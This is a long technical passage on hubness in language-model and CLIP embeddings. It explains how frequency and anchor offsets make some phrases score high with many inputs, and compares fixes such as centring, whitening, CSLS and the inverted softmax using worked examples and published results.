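In language models, frequency does create hubs, and those hubs are useful. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, gave five language models 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections and listed each model's ten most probable next tokens for each passage. Every model had at least one token that appeared in more than 10,000 of the lists. The skewness of these counts was above 40 in every case, although a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens permits much higher values than a test set of videos does.

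The hubs were mostly line breaks, punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "and". For every model and text collection, the hubs' k-occurrence had a rank correlation of at least 0.63 with their frequency in the collection. The hubs also reflected the kind of text the model was given. With passages from the Pile10k collection, the k-occurrence counts for the Pythia model had a correlation of 0.71 with word frequencies in that collection but only 0.25 with frequencies in a collection of books. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for other tokens.

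Language models differ from CLIP here because the two learn to estimate different quantities. A language model chooses among all tokens in its vocabulary, so its ideal score is $\log p(y\mid x)$, the log probability of token $y$ after passage $x$. A frequent token should therefore score high after many passages. CLIP's mismatched captions come from the training data, where common captions also appear often as wrong answers, so $p(y)$ cancels out of its ideal score.

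Nielsen and colleagues found harmful hubs in the same language models when they compared vectors with each other, for example to find the sentences closest to a given sentence. The models do not make these comparisons when they predict text, so training has not adjusted the resulting scores. Similarly, CLIP's training does not directly adjust the scores between two images.

A high k-occurrence therefore does not show that a phrase is wrong. Lin and colleagues describe an older distinction for labelled data, in which an appearance is good if the two items belong to the same class and bad if they don't. A text anchor can also be true every time it appears and still be useless, as "snapshot" is for the three invented photographs.

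### How training for detail created hubs

*SPECS* trains a CLIP variant to raise its score when a caption gains a correct detail and lower it when the caption gains a wrong one. On the paper's own test, a correct detail raised the score in 95.4 percent of cases after this training, up from 58.6 percent before it. On a set of captions with human ratings, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the ratings, compared with 0.22 for CLIPScore.

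However, the model became almost useless for choosing a caption. The table compares its accuracy before and after the training for detail. Urban-1k is a collection of city scenes with long captions.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Urban-1k, find the caption for an image | 75.8% | 0.3% |
| Urban-1k, find the image for a caption | 77.0% | 69.8% |
| MSCOCO, find the caption for an image | 52.4% | 4.5% |
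| MSCOCO, find the image for a caption | 35.5% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet, find the category | 59.9% | 11.0% |

The paper attributes the losses to hubs, captions that lie too close to many images. It gives no k-occurrence counts, but the pattern in the table supports this explanation. Large differences between anchor offsets would add many errors when choosing a caption or category name for an image but few when choosing an image for a caption, as happened on Urban-1k.

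Such offsets could arise from the training set-up. The model is trained to give higher scores to longer, correct captions, and it can do this by raising the scores of detailed captions with every image. The wrong details should have prevented this, but 90 percent of them had scrambled word order, so the model could often distinguish right from wrong details by the fluency of the text, without using the image. The objective also weighted the reward for correct details ten times as heavily as the penalty for wrong ones.

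The same doubt applies to the higher correlation with human ratings. The raters scored several captions of the same image, so if a model gives every detailed caption a high offset, its scores would correlate with the ratings of people who prefer detailed captions. Pairing each caption with a random photograph would test this directly by showing how much of the correlation remains.

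## Correcting the vectors: centring, standardizing and whitening

Offsets and stretching both come from where the vectors lie, so one remedy is to move or rescale the vectors before computing scores. Four common operations do this using statistics from a reference set, without changing the trained model. Here $m$ is the mean vector of that set, $s_k$ the standard deviation in dimension $k$, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, and $u_1, u_2,\dots$ the principal directions, in order of decreasing variance.

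| Operation | New vector | Numbers to estimate in 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | $x-m$ | 512 |
| Standardizing | $(x_k-m_k)/s_k$ in each dimension $k$ | 1,024 |
| Deleting the top $D$ directions | $x-m-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(u_i\cdot(x-m)\big)\,u_i$ | 512, plus about 512 per direction |
| Whitening | $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-m)$ | 131,840 |

### Centring and mean scores

CLIP's images and texts form separate clouds, so each needs its own mean. Suppose a user subtracts the images' mean $m_x$ from every image, leaves the anchors alone and does not restore unit length. The score of image $x$ with anchor $t$ becomes

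$$(x-m_x)\cdot t=x\cdot t-m_x\cdot t=x\cdot t-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\cdot t.$$

The last term is the anchor's mean score over the reference images. Centring the inputs is therefore the same as subtracting each anchor's mean score, which anyone can do from a table of scores without the vectors. In the table of nine invented scores, the means were 0.21 for "dog", 0.21 for "car" and 0.27 for "snapshot". Subtracting them gives the following scores.

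| | "dog" | "car" | "snapshot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Car photo | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Beach photo | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Before centring, "snapshot" ranked first for all three photographs. After centring, "dog" ranks first for the dog photo and "car" for the car photo. No anchor stands out for the beach photo, which is sensible because the list has no phrase about beaches. But centring also removes whatever an anchor has in common with all the images, so the scores no longer show that "snapshot" correctly describes the beach photo.

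The rows still have different averages (+0.02, +0.01 and −0.03), which are the input offsets, so comparisons between images remain distorted. Centring the anchors by their own mean $m_t$ removes these offsets, because it subtracts each image's average score over all anchors. Subtracting both means leaves only the specific part of each score. Ranking phrases for one image therefore requires subtracting the image mean, and ranking images for one phrase requires subtracting the text mean. Subtracting only the text mean would not change the order of the phrases for any image.

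### Restoring unit length

Centred vectors have unequal lengths, so most software normalizes them again. The score is then

$$\frac{(x-m_x)\cdot(t-m_t)}{\|x-m_x\|\,\|t-m_t\|}.$$

Restoring the centred vectors to unit length gives different results from subtracting averages alone. For a given image, dividing by the image's length scales every score equally and leaves the order of the anchors unchanged, but dividing by each anchor's length can change the order. An anchor close to the text mean is short after centring, so dividing by its length magnifies its score. Suppose "dog" has a specific part of 0.04 with a photograph and a length of 0.8 after centring, while "snapshot" has a specific part of 0.01 and a length of 0.2. "Dog" leads by 0.03 before the division, but both score 0.05 afterwards (ignoring the image's length). Restoring unit length can therefore give vague phrases back some of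 the advantage they lost through centring.

The lengths of image vectors probably matter less in CLIP, because its raw image vectors all lie at nearly the same distance from their mean. Normalizing therefore rescales most of them by similar factors.

Centring also changes the scale of the scores. Given the mean cosines that Liang and colleagues measured, centred image and text vectors typically have lengths of 0.73 and 0.70. Dividing by both lengths to compute the new cosine roughly doubles the specific part of the score, so a threshold chosen for raw cosines no longer applies.

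### Moving the two clouds together

Centring closes the modality gap by moving both modalities' means to the origin. Another common method moves the two sets of embeddings toward each other instead. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can damage classification even as the gap shrinks.

The method, called linear correction, takes the difference between the means, $g=m_x-m_t$, and shifts every image by $-\alpha g$ and every text by $+\alpha g$. At a strength $\alpha$ of 0.5, the two means meet halfway. Before normalization, the new score is

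$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t+\alpha g)=x\cdot t+\alpha\,x\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t-\alpha^2\|g\|^2.$$

When a model chooses among classes for one image, only the term $-\alpha\,g\cdot t$ differs from class to class. Each class therefore receives its own bonus, whatever the image shows. Writing out $g$ gives

$$-\alpha\,g\cdot t=\alpha\,(m_t\cdot t)-\alpha\,(m_x\cdot t).$$

The $m_x$ term subtracts a share of the anchor's average score over the images, as centring does. The $m_t$ term raises an anchor's score the more it resembles the other anchors, which centring does not do. For a typical MSCOCO caption, $m_t\cdot t$ is about 0.51 and $m_x\cdot t$ about 0.15, so the bonus at strength 0.5 is about 0.18. If one class receives a bonus of 0.20 and another 0.17, the 0.03 difference is larger than the 0.017 gap between "snake" and "turtle" in OpenAI's example.

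The unequal bonus comes entirely from moving the images. Moving only the texts adds the same amount, $\alpha\,x\cdot g$, to every class's score. This explains why Schrodi and colleagues could close the gap by shifting the text vectors with almost no change in accuracy.

Sato and colleagues tried 21 strengths from −0.5 to 0.5 with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on ten image-classification datasets. As the strength increased from zero, average accuracy first rose and then fell, although the gap kept shrinking. At 0.5, accuracy was on average 15.1 points below that of the uncorrected model. (A neighbour-based correction of the scores, called CSLS, reduced this loss to 7.4 points.)

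Classes with larger bonuses tended to receive more predictions. At strength 0.5, the Spearman (rank) correlation between a class's bonus and its number of predictions averaged 0.743 across the datasets, ranging from 0.570 for aircraft models to 0.891 for CIFAR-10. The bonus also predicted which classes would gain images that the model had previously classified correctly, with an average correlation of 0.778.

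At the setting with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 predictions went from right to wrong and only 5,238 from wrong to right. On average, the five classes that received the most newly wrong predictions in a dataset accounted for 67.2 percent of them. Two of the datasets have only ten classes, so their top five would account for at least half of the errors in any case. The best setting is a fairer comparison because it uses the same datasets. There, only 1,556 predictions became wrong, and the top five classes accounted for 39.1 percent of them.

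To test whether the bonus causes the concentration, Sato and colleagues subtracted it from the scores at strength 0.5. Predictions became less concentrated on every dataset, and accuracy partly recovered on most of them. This test gives stronger evidence than the correlations because it removes the proposed cause. The recovery may be incomplete because normalizing the shifted vectors also changes the rankings, an effect that the formula for the bonus omits.

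The larger ViT-L/14 model had the same problem, losing 10.5 points on average at the same strength. CLIPRefine, which reduces the gap through further training, largely maintained or improved accuracy. The damage therefore depends on how a method closes the gap, since a small gap is not harmful in itself.

Sato and colleagues also centred the image and text vectors after shifting them. Accuracy then varied by at most 0.7 points across all shift strengths on any dataset, compared with 18.5 points on average without centring. This was almost guaranteed, because subtracting the mean of a set of vectors removes any shift they share. The cancellation is not exact only because the vectors are normalized between the two steps.

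On the original, unshifted model, centring lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on Flowers102, a collection of flower photographs, and raised it by 4.1 points on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. When the EuroSAT prompts began with "a photo of a" instead of "a satellite photo of a", the gain was 15.3 points. One possible reason for a loss is an uneven mix of classes. If a third of the reference images show roses, "rose" has a high average score partly because it is so often correct, and centring subtracts that part of the score too. Flowers102 is the second most uneven of the ten datasets, which fits this explanation, but Sato and colleagues did not test it.

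### Standardizing each dimension

After centring, a few dimensions may still vary far more than the others and dominate the cosine. Standardizing divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that they all vary equally. It doesn't remove correlations between dimensions, and its effect depends on how the cloud of vectors is oriented relative to the axes.

Standardizing may not remove a stretch that runs diagonally to the coordinate axes. Among the four vectors (±0.99, ±0.14), two that differ only in the sign of the small entry have a cosine of 0.96. Standardizing turns the four vectors into (±1, ±1), and that cosine falls to 0. But rotating the original vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.60, 0.80), (0.80, 0.60) and their opposites. Both dimensions now have the same variance, so standardizing multiplies all entries by the same number and leaves every cosine unchanged. CLIP's coordinates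 are strongly correlated, so standardizing would leave some of the stretch in place.

CLIP's dominant coordinates also make standardizing difficult, because they vary widely in one modality and hardly at all in the other. If the texts have a standard deviation of 0.002 on such a coordinate, dividing by it makes their fluctuations as large as the variation in any other dimension, even if they mean nothing.

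*Fusion Embedding* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) adds sound to an existing model for text, images and video. It keeps the original model fixed, standardizes its text vectors and trains a new audio component to match them. It uses standardization rather than full whitening because users can shorten the model's vectors by keeping only the first entries. Standardization gives the same result whether it is done before or after shortening, whereas whitening mixes the dimensions.

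Standardizing the text vectors helped more with bare captions than with captions in the chat format that the original model expects. With bare captions, the vectors had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.946, and standardizing them raised recall at 10 (the share of audio clips with a correct caption among the first ten results) from 47.5 to 59.0 percent. With the chat format, the mean cosine was only 0.61 to 0.64, and standardizing raised recall from 59.3 to 62.6 percent.

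The 11.5-point gain with bare captions is large, but the 3.3-point gain with the chat format is less certain. Tonmoy and colleagues trained each version only once, and testing on 883 clips gives each recall figure a standard error of about 1.5 points. We also can't infer from this result what standardizing would do for a finished model such as CLIP, because the audio component here learned to match the standardized text vectors during training.

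### Whitening

Whitening equalizes the variance in every direction, including directions that run diagonally across the axes. If $\Sigma=U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal directions and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds their variances, then

$$\Sigma^{-1/2}=U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top.$$

This matrix divides the part of a vector along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction. The resulting covariance is $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}=I$, so no direction varies more than another and none are correlated. As Yu and colleagues point out, the cosine between two whitened vectors $a$ and $b$ is

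$$\frac{(a-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(b-m)}{\sqrt{(a-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-m)}\,\sqrt{(b-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(b-m)}}.$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to differences along directions where everything varies and more weight to differences where little does.

This formula assumes that both vectors come from the same cloud. Rotating a whitened cloud leaves it white, so many matrices whiten the same data. The choice of matrix doesn't affect the score between two images, because both vectors get the same rotation. But if images and texts are whitened separately, with matrices that include different rotations, matching pairs may no longer point the same way. The symmetric version above, known as ZCA whitening, adds no rotation and keeps the whitened vectors as close as possible to the originals. It still stretches the two clouds differently, so scores between images and texts must be tested again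 after whitening.

Whitening's most serious weakness is that it magnifies noise. Suppose only 100 of 500 directions carry meaning and the other 400 contain small random variation. Before whitening, the 400 directions hardly affect the cosine. Afterwards, each counts as much as a meaningful direction, so two inputs with identical meaning but independent noise have a cosine of only about 0.2.

A common safeguard is to add a small number $\varepsilon$ to every variance before taking the inverse square root. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* uses $\varepsilon=0.001$, which caps the magnification at about 32. The right value depends on the scale of the vectors. The variances of CLIP's normalized image embeddings average about 0.001 per direction, so the same $\varepsilon$ would leave many narrow directions far from equal variance.

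The paper uses whitening to prepare word vectors for the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, a common measure of social bias. One version of the test asks whether musical instruments are closer to pleasant words, and weapons to unpleasant ones. For a word $w$ and two lists $A$ and $B$ of pleasant and unpleasant words, it computes

$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

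The effect size is the average of $s$ over the instruments minus its average over the weapons, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all these words.

Whitening lowered the mean pairwise cosine from 0.386 to 0.001 in one contrastively trained sentence encoder and from 0.475 to 0.001 in another. These drops are weak evidence that whitening helps, since centring alone would bring the mean close to zero. The samples also came from WikiText-103, the same text collection used to compute the whitening statistics.

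Across seven models and ten tests, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Significance changed on four of the ten tests for the first contrastive encoder and on three for the second. Centring alone can't explain these changes. If the vectors aren't rescaled to unit length afterwards, centring shifts $s(w)$ by the same constant for every word, and the constant cancels in the effect size. The changes must come from rescaling the directions or from dividing by the new lengths.

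It is harder to say whether the new results are better. In GPT-2, the effect for instruments and weapons rose from −0.87 to 1.05. The paper treats this as a correction, because people reliably associate weapons with unpleasantness. By the same standard, whitening harmed the second contrastive encoder, whose effect on this test fell from 1.47 to 0.15.

Comparisons with human similarity ratings provide better evidence. For GPT-2, whose raw vectors had a mean cosine of 0.997, whitening raised the rank correlation with the ratings on one list of word pairs from 0.263 to 0.620. The two contrastive encoders showed no significant change on word pairs, and their correlations on sentence pairs fell from 0.840 to 0.786 and from 0.845 to 0.811. Whitening therefore helped most where raw cosine scores matched the ratings poorly and did some harm where they already matched well. The paper suggests that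 the losses may come from a mismatch between WikiText-103 and the data used to train the contrastive encoders. Noise magnified by whitening could also cause them.

Yu and colleagues whitened CLIP's image and text vectors separately and restored them to unit length before fitting their mixture of clusters. They argue that without whitening, the clusters would follow the directions in which the vectors vary most instead of grouping them by subject. This is plausible, but they report no comparison with unwhitened vectors. The mixture's advantage over the single-cloud model can't come from whitening, because that model whitens its vectors too.

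### Deleting the top directions

A user can also delete the widest directions instead of shrinking them. Mu and Viswanath (2017) proposed this for word embeddings in *All-but-the-Top*, after examining widely used sets such as word2vec and GloVe. GloVe's mean vector had a length of 3.15, while its word vectors had an average length of 8.30. Even after centring, much of the variation lay in about 10 of the 300 dimensions.

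Their procedure subtracts the mean and then removes the top $D$ principal directions, with $D$ around one hundredth of the number of dimensions. The printed algorithm contains a slip, because it uses the original vector instead of the centred one to calculate the part to remove. This leaves every word with the same constant on each deleted direction. The formula in the table of operations avoids this.

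Mu and Viswanath compared word2vec and GloVe cosines with human similarity ratings on seven collections of word pairs. The rank correlation improved in 13 of the 14 comparisons, and by 1.7 points on average over all 14. GloVe's correlation on one collection, RG65, fell from 76.96 to 74.36, although they call the improvement consistent.

The deleted directions carry some useful information. Mu and Viswanath plotted words along the top two directions and found that a word's position varied with its frequency. Frequency is mostly a distraction when judging whether two words have similar meanings, since a common word and a rare synonym should be close together. But a researcher who wants to know whether an encoder separates everyday vocabulary from technical terms would lose part of the answer by deleting these directions. The same problem could arise with images if a top direction separates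 photographs from drawings.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* reports a broader test on 19 text encoders. It classes an encoder as crowded if the most variable coordinate holds more than 1 percent of the total variance, and as well-spread otherwise. Deleting the top ten directions raised the average rank correlation between cosine and human labels from 0.324 to 0.417 in the nine crowded encoders. In the ten well-spread encoders, it lowered the average correlation by 0.014, presumably because the deleted directions carried useful information.

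### Using a different similarity measure

The same paper also compared 19 similarity measures that need no fitted values, applying them to the unmodified vectors. One of the best replaces each entry with its rank within its vector, then correlates the two lists of ranks. For (10, 3, 1, 2) and (10, 1, 3, 2), the cosine is 0.96 because the two tens dominate. The ranks are (4, 3, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 3, 2), and their correlation is only 0.2 because each 10 now counts only as the highest rank.

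In the crowded encoders, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055 in rank correlation on average, and the rank-based measure alone accounted for 0.053 of that gain. In the well-spread encoders, the best alternative gained only 0.001, which was not statistically significant. Cosine is therefore a good choice when an encoder spreads its variance evenly.

To test whether the dominant directions cause the difference, the study deleted them and repeated the comparison. Deleting the top ten directions shrank the advantage of the alternatives in the crowded encoders by 87 percent, while deleting ten random directions shrank it by only 10 percent. The loss of dimensions alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

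An encoder's training method only roughly predicted which group it belonged to. E5-Mistral is crowded despite contrastive training, and multilingual BERT is well spread without it. Checking the variances directly is more reliable.

These findings concern comparisons between texts. A rank-based measure also depends on the coordinate axes, so a rotation that leaves all of CLIP's cosines unchanged would change the measure's values. CLIP learned to match images and texts by cosine, and nothing in its loss makes the ranks of the entries in their vectors agree.

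The gains are also small compared with the differences between encoders. Even after deleting ten directions, cosine in the crowded encoders reached only 0.417, compared with 0.602 in the well-spread ones without any correction. If a well-spread encoder is available, switching to it may help more than correcting a crowded one.

### Choosing the reference set

Every correction of the vectors treats what the reference inputs have in common as irrelevant. In an album of nine pictures like the dog photo and one like the car photo, the average score for "dog" is 0.261. Centring on this album reduces the dog photo's score for "dog" to +0.009, compared with +0.06 when the reference set was the three different photographs. "Dog" still ranks first, but by so little that small errors could change the ranking. A broader reference set would preserve the information that the album is mostly about dogs.

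A broad set also has a drawback if it differs from the inputs in irrelevant ways. Centring X-rays on the mean of everyday photographs does not remove what X-rays have in common, so each anchor keeps whatever offset it has for X-rays in general.

The reference texts should also have the same form as the anchors. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) centres image vectors on the mean of the dataset under study and text vectors on the mean of the 13,000 most frequent words in MSCOCO captions. Each concept vector is an average over several captions, but the formula for the text mean uses the words themselves. If those words enter the encoder without caption templates, subtracting their mean does not remove what the templates add to every concept vector.

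*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* has a similar mismatch. For its transformer models, it estimates the mean and covariance from whole sentences, then applies them to vectors for single words, each averaged over up to 20 contexts. The near-zero mean cosine after whitening applies only to the sentences, so the words in the bias tests may still be off-centre.

The size of the reference set matters most for whitening, because whitening requires so many estimates. With fewer reference vectors than dimensions, the estimated variance is exactly zero in some directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Even the 5,000 vectors that Yu and colleagues mention for MSCOCO are not many for ViT-L/14, whose vectors have 768 entries. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, we would expect the estimates to range from about 0.37 to 1.94, based on random-matrix theory. Whitening would then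 stretch some directions about 2.3 times as much as others, although their true variances were equal.

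## Correcting the scores: allowing for hubs

A user can also lower the scores of phrases that lie close to many images, without changing the vectors. Most corrections of this kind need only a table of scores. They come largely from work on word translation and on searching photographs by caption. In the terms used in papers on search, an image read through text anchors is the query (the input), the anchors are the gallery (the items to rank), and a reference set of images is the bank (the reference queries).

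### Standardizing an anchor's scores

Subtracting an anchor's mean score removes its offset, but some phrases still have a wider range of scores than others. Standardizing removes both differences:

$$z(x,t)=\frac{s(x,t)-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of anchor $t$'s scores over the reference images. The user computes them once per anchor and has no settings to tune. The nine invented scores become the following.

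| | "dog" | "car" | "snapshot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | +1.41 | −0.56 | +0.93 |
| Car photo | −0.71 | +1.40 | +0.46 |
| Beach photo | −0.71 | −0.84 | −1.39 |

The dog and car photos now get the right phrases, but "snapshot" comes last for the beach photo, even though it is the only phrase that is true of the picture. Subtracting the means had left all three phrases tied at −0.03 for this photo. "Snapshot" has the smallest spread, so dividing by the spread makes its score the lowest. Dividing by a small spread also magnifies random variation.

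The size of a standardized score also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a phrase has one score with every image that shows its concept and a lower score with every other image. If a share $p$ of the reference images show the concept, each of them gets

$$z=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

however large the gap between the two scores. This is 9.9 for a concept in 1 percent of the images, 1 for a concept in half of them, and 0.33 for a concept in 90 percent. A correct match with a common concept therefore looks weak.

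### CSLS

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, introduced cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS. They mapped the word vectors of one language into the space of another and looked for each word's nearest neighbour there, but hubs produced many wrong translations. For an image $x$ and an anchor $t$, their correction is

$$\text{CSLS}(x,t)=2\cos(x,t)-r(x)-r(t),$$

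where $r(x)$ is the image's mean cosine with its $k$ nearest anchors and $r(t)$ is the anchor's mean cosine with its $k$ nearest images.

With $k=1$, the correction fails on the dog photo, still ranking "snapshot" above "dog". The photo's highest score is 0.29, and the highest scores of "dog" and "snapshot" are 0.27 and 0.29. The corrected score is 0.54 − 0.29 − 0.27 = −0.02 for "dog" and 0.58 − 0.29 − 0.29 = 0.00 for "snapshot". Because the dog photo is the nearest image to "dog", the correction subtracts the score of the correct match. The results are better with $k=2$.

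| | "dog" | "car" | "snapshot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | +0.035 | −0.125 | +0.015 |
| Car photo | −0.135 | +0.025 | +0.005 |
| Beach photo | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.015 |

The dog and car photos come out right, and the beach photo stays with "snapshot".

"Snapshot" remains a close second for the dog and car photos because CSLS removes only half of the anchor offset's influence. $2\cos(x,t)$ contains the offset twice, and subtracting $r(t)$ removes it once. If $k$ includes every image and every anchor, CSLS equals the input offset plus the anchor offset plus twice the specific part. With a smaller $k$, CSLS further penalizes a phrase that matches a few images very well, since those matches raise $r(t)$.

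The term $r(x)$ is the same for every anchor, so it can't change the order of phrases for one image. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding by Multilingual Neural Language Models* (2018) leaves it out for this reason. But $r(x)$ matters when a user compares scores across images or reads one score by itself. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a study of words with no equivalent in another language, uses the CSLS score of each word's nearest neighbour as a graded measure of correspondence. In the invented table, the best CSLS score is lowest for the beach photo, which has no specific match.

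But $r(x)$ changes with the list of anchors. If a user adds "sand", which scores 0.26 with the beach photo, the photo's two highest scores become 0.26 and 0.24, and its CSLS score with "snapshot" falls from −0.015 to −0.055.

Conneau and colleagues tested CSLS on 12 translation directions, each with 1,500 source words and 200,000 candidate translations. When they aligned the languages with a dictionary, CSLS raised the share of correct first choices in every direction, by 2.1 to 7.2 points. In a search for the English translations of Italian sentences, it raised that share from 53.5 to 69.5 percent. Results barely changed with $k$ set to 5, 10 or 50, but the vocabularies were far larger than most lists of text anchors. CSLS doesn't always help. *ADELT* (2023), which translates code between deep learning frameworks, compared it with plain cosine for matching function names and kept the cosine.

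### Inverted softmax

An ordinary softmax divides by a sum over the phrases for one image. The inverted softmax, which Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, divides by a sum over the images for one phrase:

$$I(x,t)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,s(x,t))}{\sum_{b}\exp(\beta\,s(b,t))}.$$

Here $b$ runs over the reference images, and $\beta$ plays the same role as CLIP's factor of 100. The result estimates how likely the phrase is to retrieve this image. A hub's sum is large, so its values are small. With $\beta = 100$, the nine invented scores give the following values.

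| | "dog" | "car" | "snapshot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.9998 | 0.0009 | 0.73 |
| Car photo | 0.0001 | 0.9988 | 0.27 |
| Beach photo | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

Each column sums to 1, and the dog and car photos again get the right phrases. The beach photo's highest value is only 0.005, which is a useful sign that no phrase on the list is specific to it. Smith and colleagues also divide by a constant for each input so that its values sum to 1. This leaves the order of the phrases unchanged but removes that sign, since "snapshot" would get 0.91 for the beach photo and "dog" only 0.58 for the dog photo.

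Smith and colleagues fitted $\beta$ to a dictionary of known translations and, to save computation, summed over 1,500 randomly chosen source words instead of all 200,000. The correction raised the share of correct first choices from 36.9 to 41.7 percent for English into Italian and from 32.2 to 37.3 percent for Italian into English. Conneau and colleagues found that CSLS did better than the inverted softmax in eight of the 12 directions, worse in three and equally well in one. For English into Chinese, the inverted softmax did worse than no correction (35.7 percent compared with 40.6).

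The need to fit $\beta$ is a practical weakness for inspection. A translator can fit it on a dictionary, but someone trying to find out what a set of images contains usually has no list of correct matches.

### Banks of reference queries

Early tests of these corrections used all the test queries at once, which a live search engine can't do because queries arrive one at a time. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a fixed bank of other queries. The method scores every gallery item against the bank once, then uses the stored scores to correct the scores for each new query. CSLS and the inverted softmax can both be used this way, each computing a different penalty from the same stored scores.

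Bogolin and colleagues found that a badly chosen bank can make results worse than no correction. With the inverted softmax, this can happen when no bank image resembles what a phrase describes. The phrase's sum is then small, so any image slightly closer to the phrase than the bank images are gets a large value. The correction can thus turn a phrase that was close to no images into a new hub.

Their safeguard, the dynamic inverted softmax, first lists the gallery items that are among the nearest for at least one bank query. It corrects a new query only if that query's nearest item is on the list, and otherwise keeps the raw similarities. This limits the damage in search, where only the order within a query matters. In inspection, it would leave some images with corrected scores and others with raw ones, so their scores for the same phrase would not be comparable.

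Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, use a simpler penalty. For an anchor, it is a constant $\alpha$ times the mean of its $k$ highest scores in the bank:

$$s'(x,t)=s(x,t)-\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b\in\text{top-}k(t)}s(b,t).$$

The penalty is one fixed number per gallery item, so the software can store it as an extra entry in the item's vector. If the query vector gets an extra entry of −1, the ordinary inner product subtracts the penalty. Chowdhury and colleagues also use a fast approximate search to find the $k$ neighbours instead of comparing every item with the whole bank. This made the method over 100 times faster and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The speedup matters for a gallery of millions of photographs, but much less for a thousand phrases, because scoring them against 10,000 images takes only ten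 million inner products.

When the task is to order phrases for one image, these corrections differ only in the number they subtract from each phrase's cosine.

| Correction | Penalty for an anchor | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | Mean of its scores in the bank | None |
| CSLS | Half the mean of its $k$ highest scores | $k$ |
| Nearest neighbour normalization | $\alpha$ times the mean of its $k$ highest scores | $k$, $\alpha$ |
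| Inverted softmax | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_b\exp(\beta\,s(b,t))$ | $\beta$ |

CSLS is therefore the special case of nearest neighbour normalization with $\alpha=0.5$. The penalty of the inverted softmax is a smoothed version of the phrase's highest score, and it grows with the number of matches. If $n$ images share the highest score and all others score much lower, the penalty is that score plus $\log(n)/\beta$. At a scale of $\beta=100$, each doubling of the number of matching images raises the penalty by about 0.007.

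### Banks on both sides

Wang, Jian and Xue (2023), in *Balance Act*, add a second bank, made of gallery items. For text anchors, this would be a set of reference phrases $u$. Their dual inverted softmax multiplies two ratios:

$$\frac{\exp(\beta_1 s(x,t))}{\sum_u\exp(\beta_1 s(t,u))}\cdot\frac{\exp(\beta_2 s(x,t))}{\sum_b\exp(\beta_2 s(b,t))}.$$

The first ratio lowers a phrase's score if the phrase resembles many other phrases. It requires scores between phrases as well as between images and phrases, and a second scale to tune. The second ratio is the ordinary inverted softmax.

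Wang and colleagues justify the second bank with a proof that a point near the mean of its own modality is also a hub for the other modality. The proof drops a term that depends on the direction from one mean to the other. That term averages out over points on all sides of a mean, but it doesn't vanish for a single point. An anchor's offset is $m_x\cdot(t-m_t)$, which depends on whether the phrase lies toward the images, and a phrase can be close to the text mean without lying in that direction. The gibberish string that Deguchi and colleagues found is a counterexample, because it scores high with photographs but lies outside the cluster of captions.

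The phrase bank may still help in practice, though Wang and colleagues found that the size of the gallery bank mattered less than the size of the query bank. Its side effect in inspection is that a vocabulary with 100 dog breeds would lower the score of "dog" on every image, because the list contains so many similar phrases.

### Estimating the bias of a prompt

A prompt's wording contributes to its anchor offset, which a user can estimate without labels by averaging the prompt's scores over images. In *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling in Text-Image Models*, Allingham and colleagues (2023) used this idea to weight prompt templates such as "a photo of a" and "a sketch of a". They rated each template by its scores on unlabelled images. Biases in the training data and test images made the raw ratings misleading, so the researchers corrected the ratings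 with average scores before computing the weights. On ImageNet, the weighted combination was more accurate than an equal average.

A template's bias matters when phrases differ in form, as when a user compares "a sketch of a dog" with "dog". It does little harm when every phrase on the list uses the same template, because it shifts all the scores by a similar amount.

A plain average may also be too crude a correction. Chowdhury and colleagues describe distribution normalization, a form of centring from 2023, as faster but less accurate in search than methods that use the whole bank. Bogolin and colleagues report that a centring method they tried was ineffective. One likely reason is that a phrase ranks first because of its highest scores, but the mean gives equal weight to its scores on every image, including those where it was never near the top.

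### Gains in retrieval

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and hubness before and after correction. The table gives their results for CLIP. Accuracy is the percentage of searches whose first result was correct, and the skewness figures are for lists of ten nearest neighbours.

| Search | Measure | Uncorrected | Inverted softmax | Dual inverted softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, image for a caption | Accuracy | 30.3 | 35.2 | 37.9 |
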